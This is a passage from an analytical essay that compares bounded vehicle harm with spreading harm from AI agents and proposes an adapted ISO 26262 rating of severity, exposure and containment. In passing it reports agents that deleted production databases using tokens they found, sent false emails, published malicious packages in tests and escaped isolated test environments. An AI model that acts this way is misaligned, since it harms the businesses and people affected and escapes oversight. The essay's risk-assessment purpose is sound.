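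| Wuhan stoppage, 2026 | More than 100 robotaxis | To other traffic, and to competitors through a licensing freeze | Months, for the freeze | The blockages, but not the delays | Being stranded in moving traffic |
| Replit deletion, 2025 | One user's database | None known | Until the user's rollback | The deletion | Lost time |
| PocketOS deletion, 2026 | One software company | To rental businesses and their customers | Three days without full data, then weeks of clean-up | The deletion, but not the lost weekend | Lost work or a disrupted rental |
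| Claude Code settings files, 2025–26 | 31,088 credentials | To anyone who copied the files | Until owners revoke each credential | Access, but not data already copied | Unknown |
| AI Village emails, 2025 | A few dozen recipients, later hundreds | False claims passed between agents | As long as recipients believe them | Nothing, though a correction was possible | Annoyance |
| Article about Shambaugh, 2026 | One man and the article's readers | To the press and its readers | Still online after the agent's apology | The page, but not what readers believed | A damaged reputation |
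| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Hugging Face and several accounts elsewhere | To users who had to replace their tokens | As long as copies of the data exist | Credentials, but not copied data | None known |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Three organisations entered, 15 systems ran a package | From the package to one company's other systems | Unnoticed for up to three months | Credentials, but not what the agents saw | None known |
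| AISI's tests, 2026 | GitHub, some of its users and others | From earlier agents to later ones | About three days | Material left in public | None known |
| Australian portal and Indian firms, 2026 | One portal and an unknown number of firms | In one case, from an American company to its contractor | Unknown | Access, but not what the agents read | Exposure of personal data |

Smart Cities Dive described the pedestrian's injuries in the Cruise crash as serious. The crash affected fewer people than almost any other case, but it did the worst known harm to a single person.

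### Physical limits and permissions

The assumption that physics caps the harm holds for one car in a collision, since an engineer who knows the car's mass and top speed can calculate the most energy it could bring to a crash before the car is built. The assumption is somewhat limited, because the Cruise robotaxi went on injuring the pedestrian while its motor ran, and a stationary car can delay an ambulance.

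An agent's permissions and the connections between the systems it can reach are the only limits on its actions. Suppose a shop lets an agent send email to one test address, and a programmer then changes the setting to the full list of 40,000 customers. One command now reaches 40,000 times as many addresses, perhaps through a change to a single line. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so raising it 40,000-fold would mean driving 200 times as fast, which is 10,000 km/h for a car that had been travelling at 50 km/h.

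Cars have software limits too, such as speed limiters, but a car with a broken limiter still can't go faster than its motor and tyres allow. Permissions have no such physical limit behind them. When the agent at PocketOS found a token that could do more than its owner intended, the agent was limited only by what the token opened, which included the production database. Most agent mistakes probably do little harm, but the harm is limited only if somebody set a limit in advance or by luck, as when the AI Village agents invented most of their email addresses.

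### What stopping ends

SAE's 2021 text gives the example of a Level 4 or 5 system that reaches a minimal risk condition by pulling onto the shoulder, switching on the hazard lamps, disabling the motor and calling for roadside assistance. The lamps to warn traffic and the call for help would be unnecessary if a stopped car posed no danger.

The Wuhan stoppage showed how much danger can remain after a car stops. Earlier reports disagreed about whether it had caused any accidents. Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions, which is consistent with both the video of a crash and the police statement that nobody was hurt. It also describes the halts as safety stops triggered by a suspected system failure. If so, this precaution left passengers in the middle of moving traffic.

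The assumption is even weaker for agents, although stopping one can be very useful. If the shop's agent sends 500 emails a minute, it takes 80 minutes to reach all 40,000 customers. An employee who stops it after ten minutes spares 35,000 people but does nothing for the 5,000 who already have the email.

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving records between two databases and deletes each batch from the old one before writing it to the new one. If someone stops it after the delete but before the write, that batch may be lost.

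Cars usually injure people by moving, so stopping a car ends that danger. Stopping a software agent prevents it from acting further, but other people can still use a key it leaked or believe a message it sent.

### Boundaries on roads and boundaries on tools

Limiting where a car may drive limits where it can do harm, and regulators can impose such a limit quickly. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on the US 101 freeway near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. From 11 November, California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. As long as Waymo obeys the order, those cars can't hit a construction worker on a California freeway, even if their software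 still has faults.

The order is a legal limit, whereas a design domain describes what a system can handle. Both restrict harm in the same way, because a car mostly does its damage where it is. The order also does not change the cars' automation level. In an example from SAE's 2021 text, a system that could drive on every road in the United States but is legally barred from crossing into Canada or Mexico is still Level 5.

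A boundary is less reliable when the car has to recognise it itself. The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents on 18 May, and the company had recalled 3,871 vehicles, but its cars entered closed lanes again in November. Construction crews move cones from night to night, so a car has to detect each new closure, whereas it needs only a map to stay off freeways altogether.

A tool permission limits an agent's first action but not that action's later effects. Claude Code wrote its settings file in the project folder, where it was supposed to, and Git then carried the file to GitHub with the rest of the project. The agent that published a package on PyPI needed access to PyPI, but not to any of the 15 systems that later ran the package.

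*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on designing agents for regulated work, argues that whether someone can reverse an action depends on what the tool does and how practical a rollback is, not on who authorised the action. An email that a manager has approved is as hard to recall as one that an agent sent unprompted.

The assumption would hold for an agent with no connection to anything outside its test environment, provided nobody moved its files elsewhere. OpenAI meant the environment for its ExploitGym tests to be isolated this way, but agents got out.

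### What to count

Assessing one vehicle at a time works for a collision like Cruise's, but not for a fault in shared software or an update that fails to correct one. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that US investigators are looking into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles because some had passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed a fix.

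Choosing the wrong unit can also produce wrong numbers. *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) put Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet at more than 800 cars. This is further evidence that SFCTA's figure for stalled robotaxis in the blackout counts stops rather than cars. A company deciding how many remote assistants it needs should look at the stops, while a fire department would care most about the few cars that obstructed emergency services.

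J3016 contains a reason not to treat each car as independent. SAE advises against the word "autonomous" partly because it doesn't show whether a vehicle relies on outside help for important functions. Waymo's cars relied on remote assistants in this way during the blackout.

For agents, it makes more sense to count harm by credential than by run, meaning everything an agent does between starting a task and stopping, since the harm can continue until someone revokes the credential. Counting by run fails when runs share a credential. If ten runs leak the same password, the company has one password to change, and a single run that leaves a key in public can lead to many intrusions. When OpenAI's agents regained control of its software store, the agents that left the keys and the agents that used them were both necessary, but counting by run would have put the blame on only one group.

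### The objection that J3016 has no severity scale

SAE could fairly reply that none of this affects J3016, because the document contains no scale of harm for the cases to refute. In the 2021 text, SAE warns against calling a feature "unsafe" for failing to meet the definition of Level 4. It also describes the levels as nominal rather than ordinal, meaning the numbers are labels and Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3.

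The objection is right about the document, but people who write scales for agents sometimes come close to the mistake of treating a level as a guide to how much harm is possible. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiers of access to advanced AI systems and includes an autonomy scale that it calls ordinal. The top two autonomy levels push a system towards Tier 3 even if its capabilities alone would put it in Tier 2, on the grounds that autonomy "multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify and measure agents, describes another scale that gives examples of risks for each autonomy level, from over-reliance at Level 1 to mass job losses at Level 4.

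Neither fully makes this mistake. The tier proposal also has a separate axis for consequences, which raises the tier of systems used in fields such as aviation or mass communication. Autonomy also affects risk. Suppose one email in 100 contains a serious error, and a human reviewer catches nine out of ten of these. Then one email in 1,000 goes out with a serious error, compared with one in 100 without the reviewer. An unsupervised agent may also continue for longer before anyone notices a problem.

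But the reviewer doesn't change how many people an email reaches once she lets it through. Autonomy is therefore a better guide to how often errors escape and how long they continue than to the most harm one error can do. The tier proposal partly hides this distinction because its highest autonomy level includes agents that can acquire resources or create other agents. These abilities are powers as well as freedoms, and they could increase an agent's reach even if a person approved every use.

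### Two agents at the same level

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator at the bottom through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the top. Suppose the shop runs two observer-level agents on the same model. One works in a test folder with 200 invented customer records, on a computer with no network connection. The other can email all 40,000 customers.

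The shop asks both agents to announce a 10% discount, and both write 100% by mistake. The agent working in the test folder produces 200 bad drafts, which a programmer deletes. The other agent sends the offer to every customer on the list. If 2% of them place an order before the shop notices, it has 800 orders to honour or cancel, and some customers may have forwarded the offer to friends who are not on the list. Both agents have the same autonomy level and make the same error, so neither the level nor the error explains the difference in harm.

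If the shop makes the second agent ask for approval before each mailing, its autonomy level drops below that of the agent in the folder, but a hurried employee can still approve the wrong discount for 40,000 people. A manager who used the levels to decide which agent needed more attention would pick the one in the folder.

Feng and colleagues avoid this mistake by separating an agent's autonomy from its tools and surroundings. They describe an agent that processes large numbers of calculations without supervision but whose only tool is a calculator. The agent has high autonomy but can do very little besides calculate.

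Kasirzadeh and Gabriel try to measure that power with their efficacy score, which runs from 0 to 5. The score combines how much control an agent has over its environment with the kind of environment, which can be simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world through people) or physical. Even this score could rank the shop's agents in the wrong order. The first agent can change everything in its folder, which could score 3 as comprehensive control of a simulated environment. The second can only send email, which could score 2 as a limited set of actions in a mediated environment.

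The second agent should arguably score a 3 as well, since a message to 40,000 people is more than a minor impact, but then the two agents would only tie. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scores as initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added, and the shop's agents are a good reason to add scale.

### What "unbounded" means

The harm from the second agent is not literally unbounded, because every real network contains a finite number of people and machines. The shop has 40,000 customers, and CrowdStrike's file could crash only the Windows computers that received it.

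Physics bounds the harm a car can do, and the car's maximum energy is the same in every city. The bound on the harm from a mass email depends instead on the mailing list, on whom the recipients know and on what their software does with incoming mail. Other people can raise it without touching the agent, for example by importing 10,000 addresses from a company the shop has just bought. The bound is still finite, but often nobody knows what it is because nobody has tried to work it out.

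A known bound can also be too high to help with planning. The malicious package from Anthropic's test ran on 15 systems in about an hour, but in principle it could have run on every computer that installs software from PyPI. A plan for 15 systems would be inadequate if a similar package stayed up for a week, and it would be absurd to prepare for every Python user in the world. "Unbounded" is reasonable shorthand here only if readers understand it to mean that there is no physical limit and no other limit low enough to rely on.

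### Where the car is more dangerous

A car failure, however, can hurt one person more severely than most agent errors can. It can kill someone within seconds, without anyone else acting. Most agent errors can't, because a false email or a missing record injures a person only if someone or something acts on it. That extra step is a chance to prevent the harm, as when a maintainer in AISI's tests refused an agent's malicious code.

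NHTSA recorded injuries but no deaths in the Cruise incidents it reviewed. None of the agent cases in the table involved a known physical injury, although some affected far more people. The cases were not chosen to be representative, so they can't be used to estimate a rate of harm for either technology, but they fit the difference between bounded harm from vehicles and spreading harm from agents.

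Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give their highest efficacy scores to agents in physical environments, reasoning that changes there persist and can't simply be reset. That is right for injuries. Their scheme fits software less well, because it assumes that an agent without physical means affects the outside world through people. When software acts on an agent's output automatically, nobody has the chance to refuse. No person decided to run the malicious package on the security company's scanner, and no person had to confirm the deletion at PocketOS.

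Whether a car is more dangerous to one person than a software agent is therefore depends on what the agent is connected to. If an agent can set the dose on a hospital's infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins, one wrong command could kill a patient about as directly as a car kills a pedestrian. If it controls 300 pumps, the same command could reach 300 patients.

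## Rating agent actions with the ISO 26262 scales

A hospital that let an agent control its infusion pumps would need to know which of the agent's possible errors called for the strongest safeguards. Carmakers use ISO 26262 to decide this for vehicles, rating each hazard for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). The three ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. A higher ASIL means stricter requirements for designing and testing the safeguards against that hazard.

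### How engineers rate a vehicle hazard

In 2018, NHTSA published an assessment of lane centring, a feature that steers a car to keep it in its lane. The analysts applied seven prompts, such as "more than intended" and "not requested", to 24 functions of the system to find ways each could go wrong. They found 153 possible malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to at least one of five hazards. In one hazard, the system steers too little and the car leaves its lane.

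The analysts then combined the hazards with 48 driving situations, which differed in speed, road type, whether pedestrians were present and whether the driver was manoeuvring. For each combination, they worked out what crash might follow and chose a class from each column of this table.

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
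| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure rates how often a car is in a situation where a given malfunction would be dangerous, not how often the malfunction happens. So motorway driving has a high exposure even if the steering almost never fails there. Controllability rates the chance that people can avoid the harm by reacting in time.

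A simple sum replaces the standard's lookup table, as Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*:

total = S + E + C

A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total gives no ASIL, and neither does any combination that includes a zero. Hazards without an ASIL need only ordinary good engineering, which the standard calls quality management. Excluding zeros, there are 36 combinations. One of them gives D, three give C, six give B, eight give A, and the other 18 give no ASIL.

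Suppose a car with a Level 2 lane-centring feature is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, and its driver has stopped paying attention. The system steers too little, and the car leaves the road and hits a rigid obstacle. NHTSA rated the severity S3 because the crash could kill someone. It chose E4 because cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in such conditions, and C3 because an inattentive driver could hardly respond in time. These ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. The analysts rated the hazard in every situation and assigned the worst result to the hazard as a whole.

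A fatal hazard can still have a low ASIL. With S3, C3 and the lowest non-zero exposure, E1, the total is 7, which gives ASIL A. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) stress in a companion report, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, that a low ASIL doesn't make the possible injury any less severe. It means the situation is rarer or people are more likely to avoid the harm.

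A feature's automation level can also change a hazard's ASIL. NHTSA rated the hazard of steering too little as B at Level 1 and D at Levels 3 to 5. At Level 2, it rated the hazard B with an attentive driver and D with an inattentive one. The likely crash is the same in every case, but an attentive driver has a better chance of preventing it. NHTSA rated the hazard of steering too much as D at every level, probably because even an attentive driver has little time to correct a sudden swerve.

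### Applying the unchanged scales to an email

NHTSA's prompts for finding malfunctions work well for agents. If an agent's function is to email a customer, "more than intended" could mean emailing the whole mailing list, and "not requested" could mean sending unsolicited messages like those from the AI Village.

The severity scale works less well. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly offers one customer a 100% discount and later sends the same offer to all 40,000. Nobody gets hurt, so both errors are S0 and neither gets an ASIL. ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, and Schildbach points out that this excludes damage to property, even to the car itself. The deletion of PocketOS's database would also be S0, and so would a leak of 200,000 medical records, unless the leak led to an injury.

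This is sensible for a standard about brakes and steering, but it would be a poor guide for an office that uses agents, because nearly everything that could go wrong there would fall into the same class.

The scale has another problem when agents can injure people, because its top rating, S3, covers any number of deaths. The standard defines severity as harm to "one or more individuals", so a wrong dose is rated S3 whether it kills one patient or 300. Similarly, a car crash that kills one person gets the same severity as one that kills a family of five.

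Controllability also stops distinguishing between hazards when nobody is driving. NHTSA found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for Levels 4 and 5 and chose C3 for both, partly because such vehicles may have no steering wheel or pedals. Schildbach expects controllability to generally rise to C3 from Level 3 upward. The total then becomes S + E + 3, so ratings differ only by severity and exposure. If every unsupervised agent also got C3, an agent that changed a pump's dose immediately would rate the same as one whose changes took effect after ten minutes, during which an automatic check could cancel them.

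*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) quotes the ISO 26262 definition of controllability as referring to the reactions of "the driver", while NHTSA quotes it as referring to "the persons involved", who may include passengers and people near the vehicle. The broader wording suits agents better, since the person who stops an agent's error is often an outsider, like the maintainer in AISI's tests.

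### An illustrative severity scale for agents

An adapted rating can add three numbers as in ISO 26262 but change what each one measures. The version here is an untested illustration, and its thresholds were chosen by judgment rather than measured.

Severity depends on how badly an error harms each person and how many people it reaches.

| Harm to each person | Fewer than 100 people | 100 to 9,999 people | 10,000 people or more |
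|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as annoyance or a late delivery | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Serious, such as exposed private records or a large financial loss | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Life-threatening or fatal | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If an error does several kinds of harm, the worst one determines the rating. The number of people affected should include those affected indirectly. If an email goes to 40,000 people and its effect has a reproduction number of 0.5, the expected total is 80,000 people.

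Severity then falls by one if people have a tested way to undo most of the harm within a day. A backup counts only if the agent doesn't have permission to delete it. Schildbach describes a similar rule in ISO 26262, which lets engineers give each of two redundant parts a lower ASIL only if either could do the job alone and the two are sufficiently independent.

The severity table contains a moral judgement. No number of minor harms scores higher than one serious harm, and no number of serious harms scores higher than one death. Someone who thinks that ruining 10,000 people financially is worse than a single death would have to change the middle row. ISO 26262 covers only injuries, so it doesn't have to weigh financial ruin against death, but a scale for agents does.

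### How often agents take irreversible actions

For an agent, exposure can be the share of its tasks in which it is able to take the action being rated. E4 covers more than 10% of tasks, E3 covers 1 to 10%, E2 covers 0.1 to 1%, and E1 covers anything rarer. The boundaries of E3 and E4 match the examples in ISO 26262, which use shares of a car's operating time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best public figure on how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers whose software uses its models. A tool call is a request by the model to use a tool, such as to edit a file or send a message. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all the calls sampled, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have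 a human involved in some way.

A share of 0.8% would be E2, but the class depends on the unit. If an agent makes 100 calls per task, and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the probability of at least one irreversible call in a task is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

That would be E4, but the irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work. A coding agent might make none in a week, while a customer service agent might make one in every task by sending an email, so the average may describe neither well. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and the sample gives extra weight to jobs with many steps, such as repeated file edits. Both probably lower the share of irreversible calls.

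Counting calls also doesn't show how many people an action affects, because an email to one customer and an email to 40,000 can each take one call. Anthropic looked at each call in isolation, so it could have missed harm that arises from several steps. For example, Claude Code saved a password in a settings file, which was easy to reverse until Git published the file.

The figures have other weaknesses. Claude classified the calls, privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data, and the method could not separate real use from tests. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

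Most importantly for a risk rating, the 0.8% covers only actions that agents took, but exposure should also include actions they could have taken. Anyone rating the PocketOS agent in advance would have needed to know about the token it later found in an unrelated file.

### Stopping an effect before it spreads

For driverless cars, Shinde and colleagues propose rating "transferability" in place of the driver's reaction. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to switch to a fallback and reach a safe condition within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time between a fault and the dangerous event it could cause if nothing intervened. The classes run from T0, a seamless transfer to a fully redundant system, to T3, where no workable fallback exists. The researchers offer transferability as a supplement to ISO 26262.

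The corresponding question for an agent is whether someone or something can contain an error before it spreads. Containment succeeds if

time to notice + time to act < time until the effect spreads

A fault in a car's steering may leave the driver only a second or two to react. The time available to stop an agent's mistake varies much more, and the agent's owner can often change it. An email normally leaves the sender's control within seconds, but if a shop holds bulk mail for 30 minutes, its staff have that long to notice a mistake and cancel the mailing.

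In the adapted rating, containment replaces controllability. An error is rated K1 if people or automatic systems contain it in time in at least 99% of cases, K2 if they do so in at least 90%, and K3 otherwise. The examples in ISO 26262 use the same percentages for the share of drivers who can avoid harm.

Shinde and colleagues require a success rate to be accompanied by the test conditions, the number of trials and the lower end of the confidence interval, which is the lowest success rate reasonably consistent with the results. Suppose the shop plants an error in its system 20 times and the staff catch it every time. With a true success rate of p, the chance of 20 successes in a row is p²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 0.86, so 20 perfect drills are consistent with a success rate as low as 86%, and the rating stays at K3. The shop would need 29 successes in a row to support K2 and 299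 to support K1.

They also distinguish the fallback engineers designed from the one a vehicle can achieve in a given place. A plan to stop on the shoulder doesn't help if the shoulder is blocked. Similarly, an alert about an agent is useless if it arrives on a Saturday and nobody reads it until Monday. Even someone who reads an alert promptly may not act on it, as OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June showed.

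### Rating an email, a deletion and a leaked key

The shop can now rate several possible errors, using the same three numbers for each.

| Error | Severity | Exposure | Containment | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong offer emailed to one customer | 0 | 4 | 3 | – | None |
| Wrong offer emailed to 40,000 customers | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | B |
| Live order database deleted | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | A |
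| Key to 40,000 customers' private records published | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |

As in ISO 26262, a severity of zero means no grade. Totals above 10, which are possible for errors that could kill 100 people or more, also count as D. Unlike ASILs, these grades carry no engineering requirements.

The agent that writes to customers can reach the whole mailing list in every task, so exposure to a mass email is E4. The harm to each customer is minor, but the number of customers raises severity to 2. The shop holds bulk mail for half an hour, and an employee caught the planted error in all 40 drills. This supports a success rate of about 93%, so containment is K2. Without the delay, containment would be K3 and the grade would be C.

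Deleting the order database would cause minor harm to 40,000 customers and serious harm to the few people who run the shop. Either harm alone would give a severity of 2. The shop has a backup in a separate account and has shown that it can restore the data in three hours, which lowers the severity to 1. The coding agent gets permission to delete storage in 5% of its tasks, so exposure is E3. Containment is K3 because customers would notice missing orders within minutes. If the permission also covered the backup, severity would return to 2 and the grade would rise from A to B.

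The leaked key gets the highest grade because the shop cannot take back copied records and the agent handles the key in every task. The shop uses two scanners to check all code for keys before publishing it. If they caught the same share as the two scanners in Apiiro's study, they would stop about 81% of leaks, which is too few for K2.

The ratings also show which changes would help most. Better supervision of the mass email would lower its total from 8 to 7 at best. If the shop limited the agent to 50 recipients at a time and made it wait for approval after each batch, the severity rating would fall to zero. The leaked key is harder to fix because the shop needs its customer records, but the shop could give the coding agent a key that opens only made-up test data.

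### Existing schemes that cover more than injury

Engineers have already extended vehicle ratings beyond injury, mainly to deal with hackers. EVITA, an EU-funded research project on the security of in-car networks that ran from 2008 to 2011, rated attacks for injury, loss of privacy, financial loss and interference with the vehicle's operation. It also added a severity class for attacks on several vehicles, so a threat of fatal injuries is class 3 if it affects one vehicle and class 4 if it affects more.

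EVITA's extra class would separate the flaw in the recalled Jeeps from a fault in a single car. But an attack on two cars and an attack on 1.4 million would both be class 4. In the shop example, the same approach would distinguish one wrong email from two, but not two from 40,000.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard published in 2021, assessors rate safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts on road users as severe, major, moderate or negligible. They keep the four ratings separate at this stage, so they don't have to decide how much money is equivalent to an injury. The standard has no separate rating for the number of people affected. The adapted rating for agents would be easier to defend if it also kept the kinds of impact separate, though a company would then have several results to compare.

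The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security staff use to score weaknesses in software, comes closest to covering propagation. FIRST, an international association of security teams, released version 4.0 in 2023. Security staff rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the system with the weakness and again for "subsequent systems", meaning other systems harmed as a result. This distinction would help describe how the PocketOS deletion affected the rental businesses.

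CVSS 4.0 also has an optional rating, which does not affect the score, for whether a system recovers by itself, needs someone to repair it or cannot recover. The rating for impact on subsequent systems does affect the score, but its highest value is the same whether a weakness seriously affects one other company or a thousand. An adapted rating for agents could borrow the separate impact categories of ISO/SAE 21434 and the subsequent-system rating of CVSS 4.0, but it would still need its own way to count the people affected.

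### Objections to adding the class numbers

In ISO 26262, adding the severity and exposure numbers is only a convenient way to remember a table that experts agreed on. The sum may seem meaningless otherwise, because the numbers rank the classes without measuring them. A fatal injury (S3), for example, isn't three times as bad as a light one (S1).

Adding the ratings makes some sense for exposure and controllability. In the standard's examples, each step between the higher classes represents roughly a tenfold change, from 1% to 10% of driving time or from one driver in 100 failing to avoid harm to one in ten. Adding these steps is like multiplying the probabilities, as with logarithms. But nobody has shown that the step from a severe injury to a fatal one also represents a tenfold change.

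The meaning of the final letter is also unclear. According to *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024), ISO 26262 neither states how much risk is acceptable nor quantifies how far the measures for each ASIL reduce it. The paper says this approach worked for existing driver assistance systems, where engineers could use a human driver's abilities as a rough standard for acceptable risk. Agents have no comparable standard, so a grade of B for the shop's mass email only ranks it against other errors on the same scale.

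Even that ranking depends on the thresholds. If the last column of the severity table began at 50,000 people instead of 10,000, the mass email's severity would fall from 2 to 1 and its grade from B to A, tying it with the deletion. The leaked key would stay at D. A company that used such a scale should try several sets of thresholds and trust only the rankings that stay the same.

An estimate in ordinary units, such as wrong emails per year, would avoid some of these problems. Suppose the shop sends 500 bulk mailings a year, each to 40,000 people, and one mailing in 10,000 contains a serious error. That gives an average of 0.05 faulty mailings, or 2,000 wrong emails, a year. If the agent also writes 200,000 individual emails a year with an error rate of one in 1,000, 200 of those will be wrong on average. Bulk mail therefore produces ten times as many wrong emails, although its error rate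 is a tenth of that for individual emails. But this calculation requires reliable error rates, which are hard to obtain for agents.

### Failure rates that change

Carmakers can set numerical targets for random hardware faults. For ASIL D, Schildbach gives a limit of ten faults in a billion hours, or one in about 11,400 years of continuous operation. Software differs, he explains, because its errors are usually systematic, caused by faulty requirements or code. Even independent teams can make the same errors, so a second version of the software does not reliably protect against a mistake in the first.

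Testing can estimate how often an agent makes serious errors, but only while the agent and its work stay the same. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one bulk mailing in 10,000 contains a serious error, the shop would need about 30,000 mailings in a row without a serious error. At 500 mailings a year, that would take 60 years. If the AI company replaced the model in the meantime, the earlier results might no longer apply. Schildbach raises the same problem for automated vehicles, where strictly speaking nobody may change the system during such a test.

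According to GitGuardian's figures, the rate of leaked credentials in Claude Code commits more than halved between August and December 2025. A company that set its safeguards by the August rate would soon have been relying on an outdated figure, and the rate could later rise.

ISO 26262 and the adapted rating both partly avoid this problem because exposure covers situations rather than failures. A new model doesn't change the length of the mailing list or the permissions of a key. But containment depends on people's habits, which change. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

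Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. Interrupting can work well when an agent is halfway through rewriting a program, since the user can discard the result, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent. An agent's containment rating for irreversible actions could therefore get worse as its users gain experience, even if the software stays the same. A company would need to repeat the drills from time to time, as well as whenever it changed the model or its permissions.

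### Disagreement between raters

Two people may also give the same error different ratings. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses from car industry projects. Two safety engineers independently reviewed each one and agreed on about 90% of the ratings and descriptions. A senior engineer settled the disagreements.

That is good agreement, but the conditions were favourable. The engineers had practised together on the definitions, and every case concerned the same malfunction, unrequested drive force from the car. They were also reviewing analyses that other experts had already completed, which may have made their answers more similar. If two raters agreed 90% of the time on each of the three ratings independently, they would agree on all three in only about 73% of cases. People rating agents would have neither a shared training course nor years of examples,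 so they would probably agree less.

AI models do not yet solve this problem. The same study tested nine of them, including GPT-5.5, on assigning ASILs. The best score was 0.261 on a measure where 1 is perfect and every class counts equally. Asking the models to write out their reasoning often made the ratings worse. The share of hazards that were given no ASIL when they should have had A, B or C rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. This is the more dangerous kind of mistake, because it misses hazards that need safeguards. Newer models may do better.

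A company can reduce the disagreement by giving raters figures from its own records, such as the size of a mailing list and the share of tasks in which an agent holds a key. Raters still have to judge how badly an error would harm each person. Without enough drills, they also have to judge the chance of containment, which replaces the controllability rating, a main source of the models' errors.

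## Rating and limiting reach separately from autonomy

In the shop example, better supervision made the mass email slightly less risky, while sending it in batches of 50 removed most of the risk. Supervision mainly changes an agent's autonomy, and a limit on recipients changes its reach. Several schemes for classifying agents now rate autonomy and reach separately, with mixed success.

### Autonomy as a design choice

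Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. To show that this is a choice, they describe one agent at each of their five levels, with the same model, tools, computer and task. The task is to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. At Level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests searches. At Level 3, the agent plans and does the research but asks the user for advice. At Level 5, it delivers a finished report, and the user can only read its activity logs or press an emergency off-switch.

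Because the tools stay the same, the agent could reach just as many people at Level 1 as at Level 5.

Feng and colleagues also explain how a level can mislead people in safety tests. Suppose a test measures whether an agent can earn money on its own. A Level 5 agent might pass, while a Level 4 agent fails because it has to wait for approval. If a user can give that approval with one click, the two agents carry similar risks.

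They propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body certifies the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. If the developer adds a tool that can change a database, the old certificate no longer applies. This condition is useful because it makes someone look again when the agent's reach may have grown. But the certificate would state only an autonomy level and would miss any access that nobody had listed, such as the token at PocketOS.

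### A second scale for what an agent can do

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* keeps Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels and adds five levels of agency, meaning what an agent can perceive and affect.

| Agency level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work with the text it receives | Summarise a document |
| 2 | Use local tools with no outside access | Check a form for missing fields |
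| 3 | Read outside sources | Search a database of court cases |
| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo | Create a draft note for a caseworker |
| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo | Submit a final filing or a payment |

With separate scales for autonomy and agency, a designer can describe an agent that monitors new laws unsupervised but can barely change anything, or one that submits official filings but only on a person's command. The paper recommends giving an agent less agency as its autonomy rises, because people have fewer chances to correct a more autonomous agent. This is plausible, but the paper only sketches the trade-off and doesn't test it.

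Some actions are hard to place on the agency scale. Reading ranks below any action that changes something outside the agent, but the coding assistant that opened a file of passwords sent the passwords to another company just by reading the file.

Email is also hard to rate as reversible or irreversible. In one of the paper's examples, a public body's agent emails incoming documents to the responsible department. The paper rates this as reversible and counts on the recipients to notice mistakes. A colleague who receives the wrong document can forward it, but may already have read it. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Both judgements may be reasonable, because internal email is easier to correct than email to customers. If so, a company should rate email by recipient rather than give the email tool one rating for every use.

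Anthropic also found that more autonomous actions can be less risky. It had Claude rate tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated system health checks averaged 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A company that supervised agents according to autonomy alone would watch the health checks more closely. These examples come from the extremes of the data, and some of the activity may have been simulated, so they don't show how often the two ratings differ.

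### Schemes that borrow from vehicle levels

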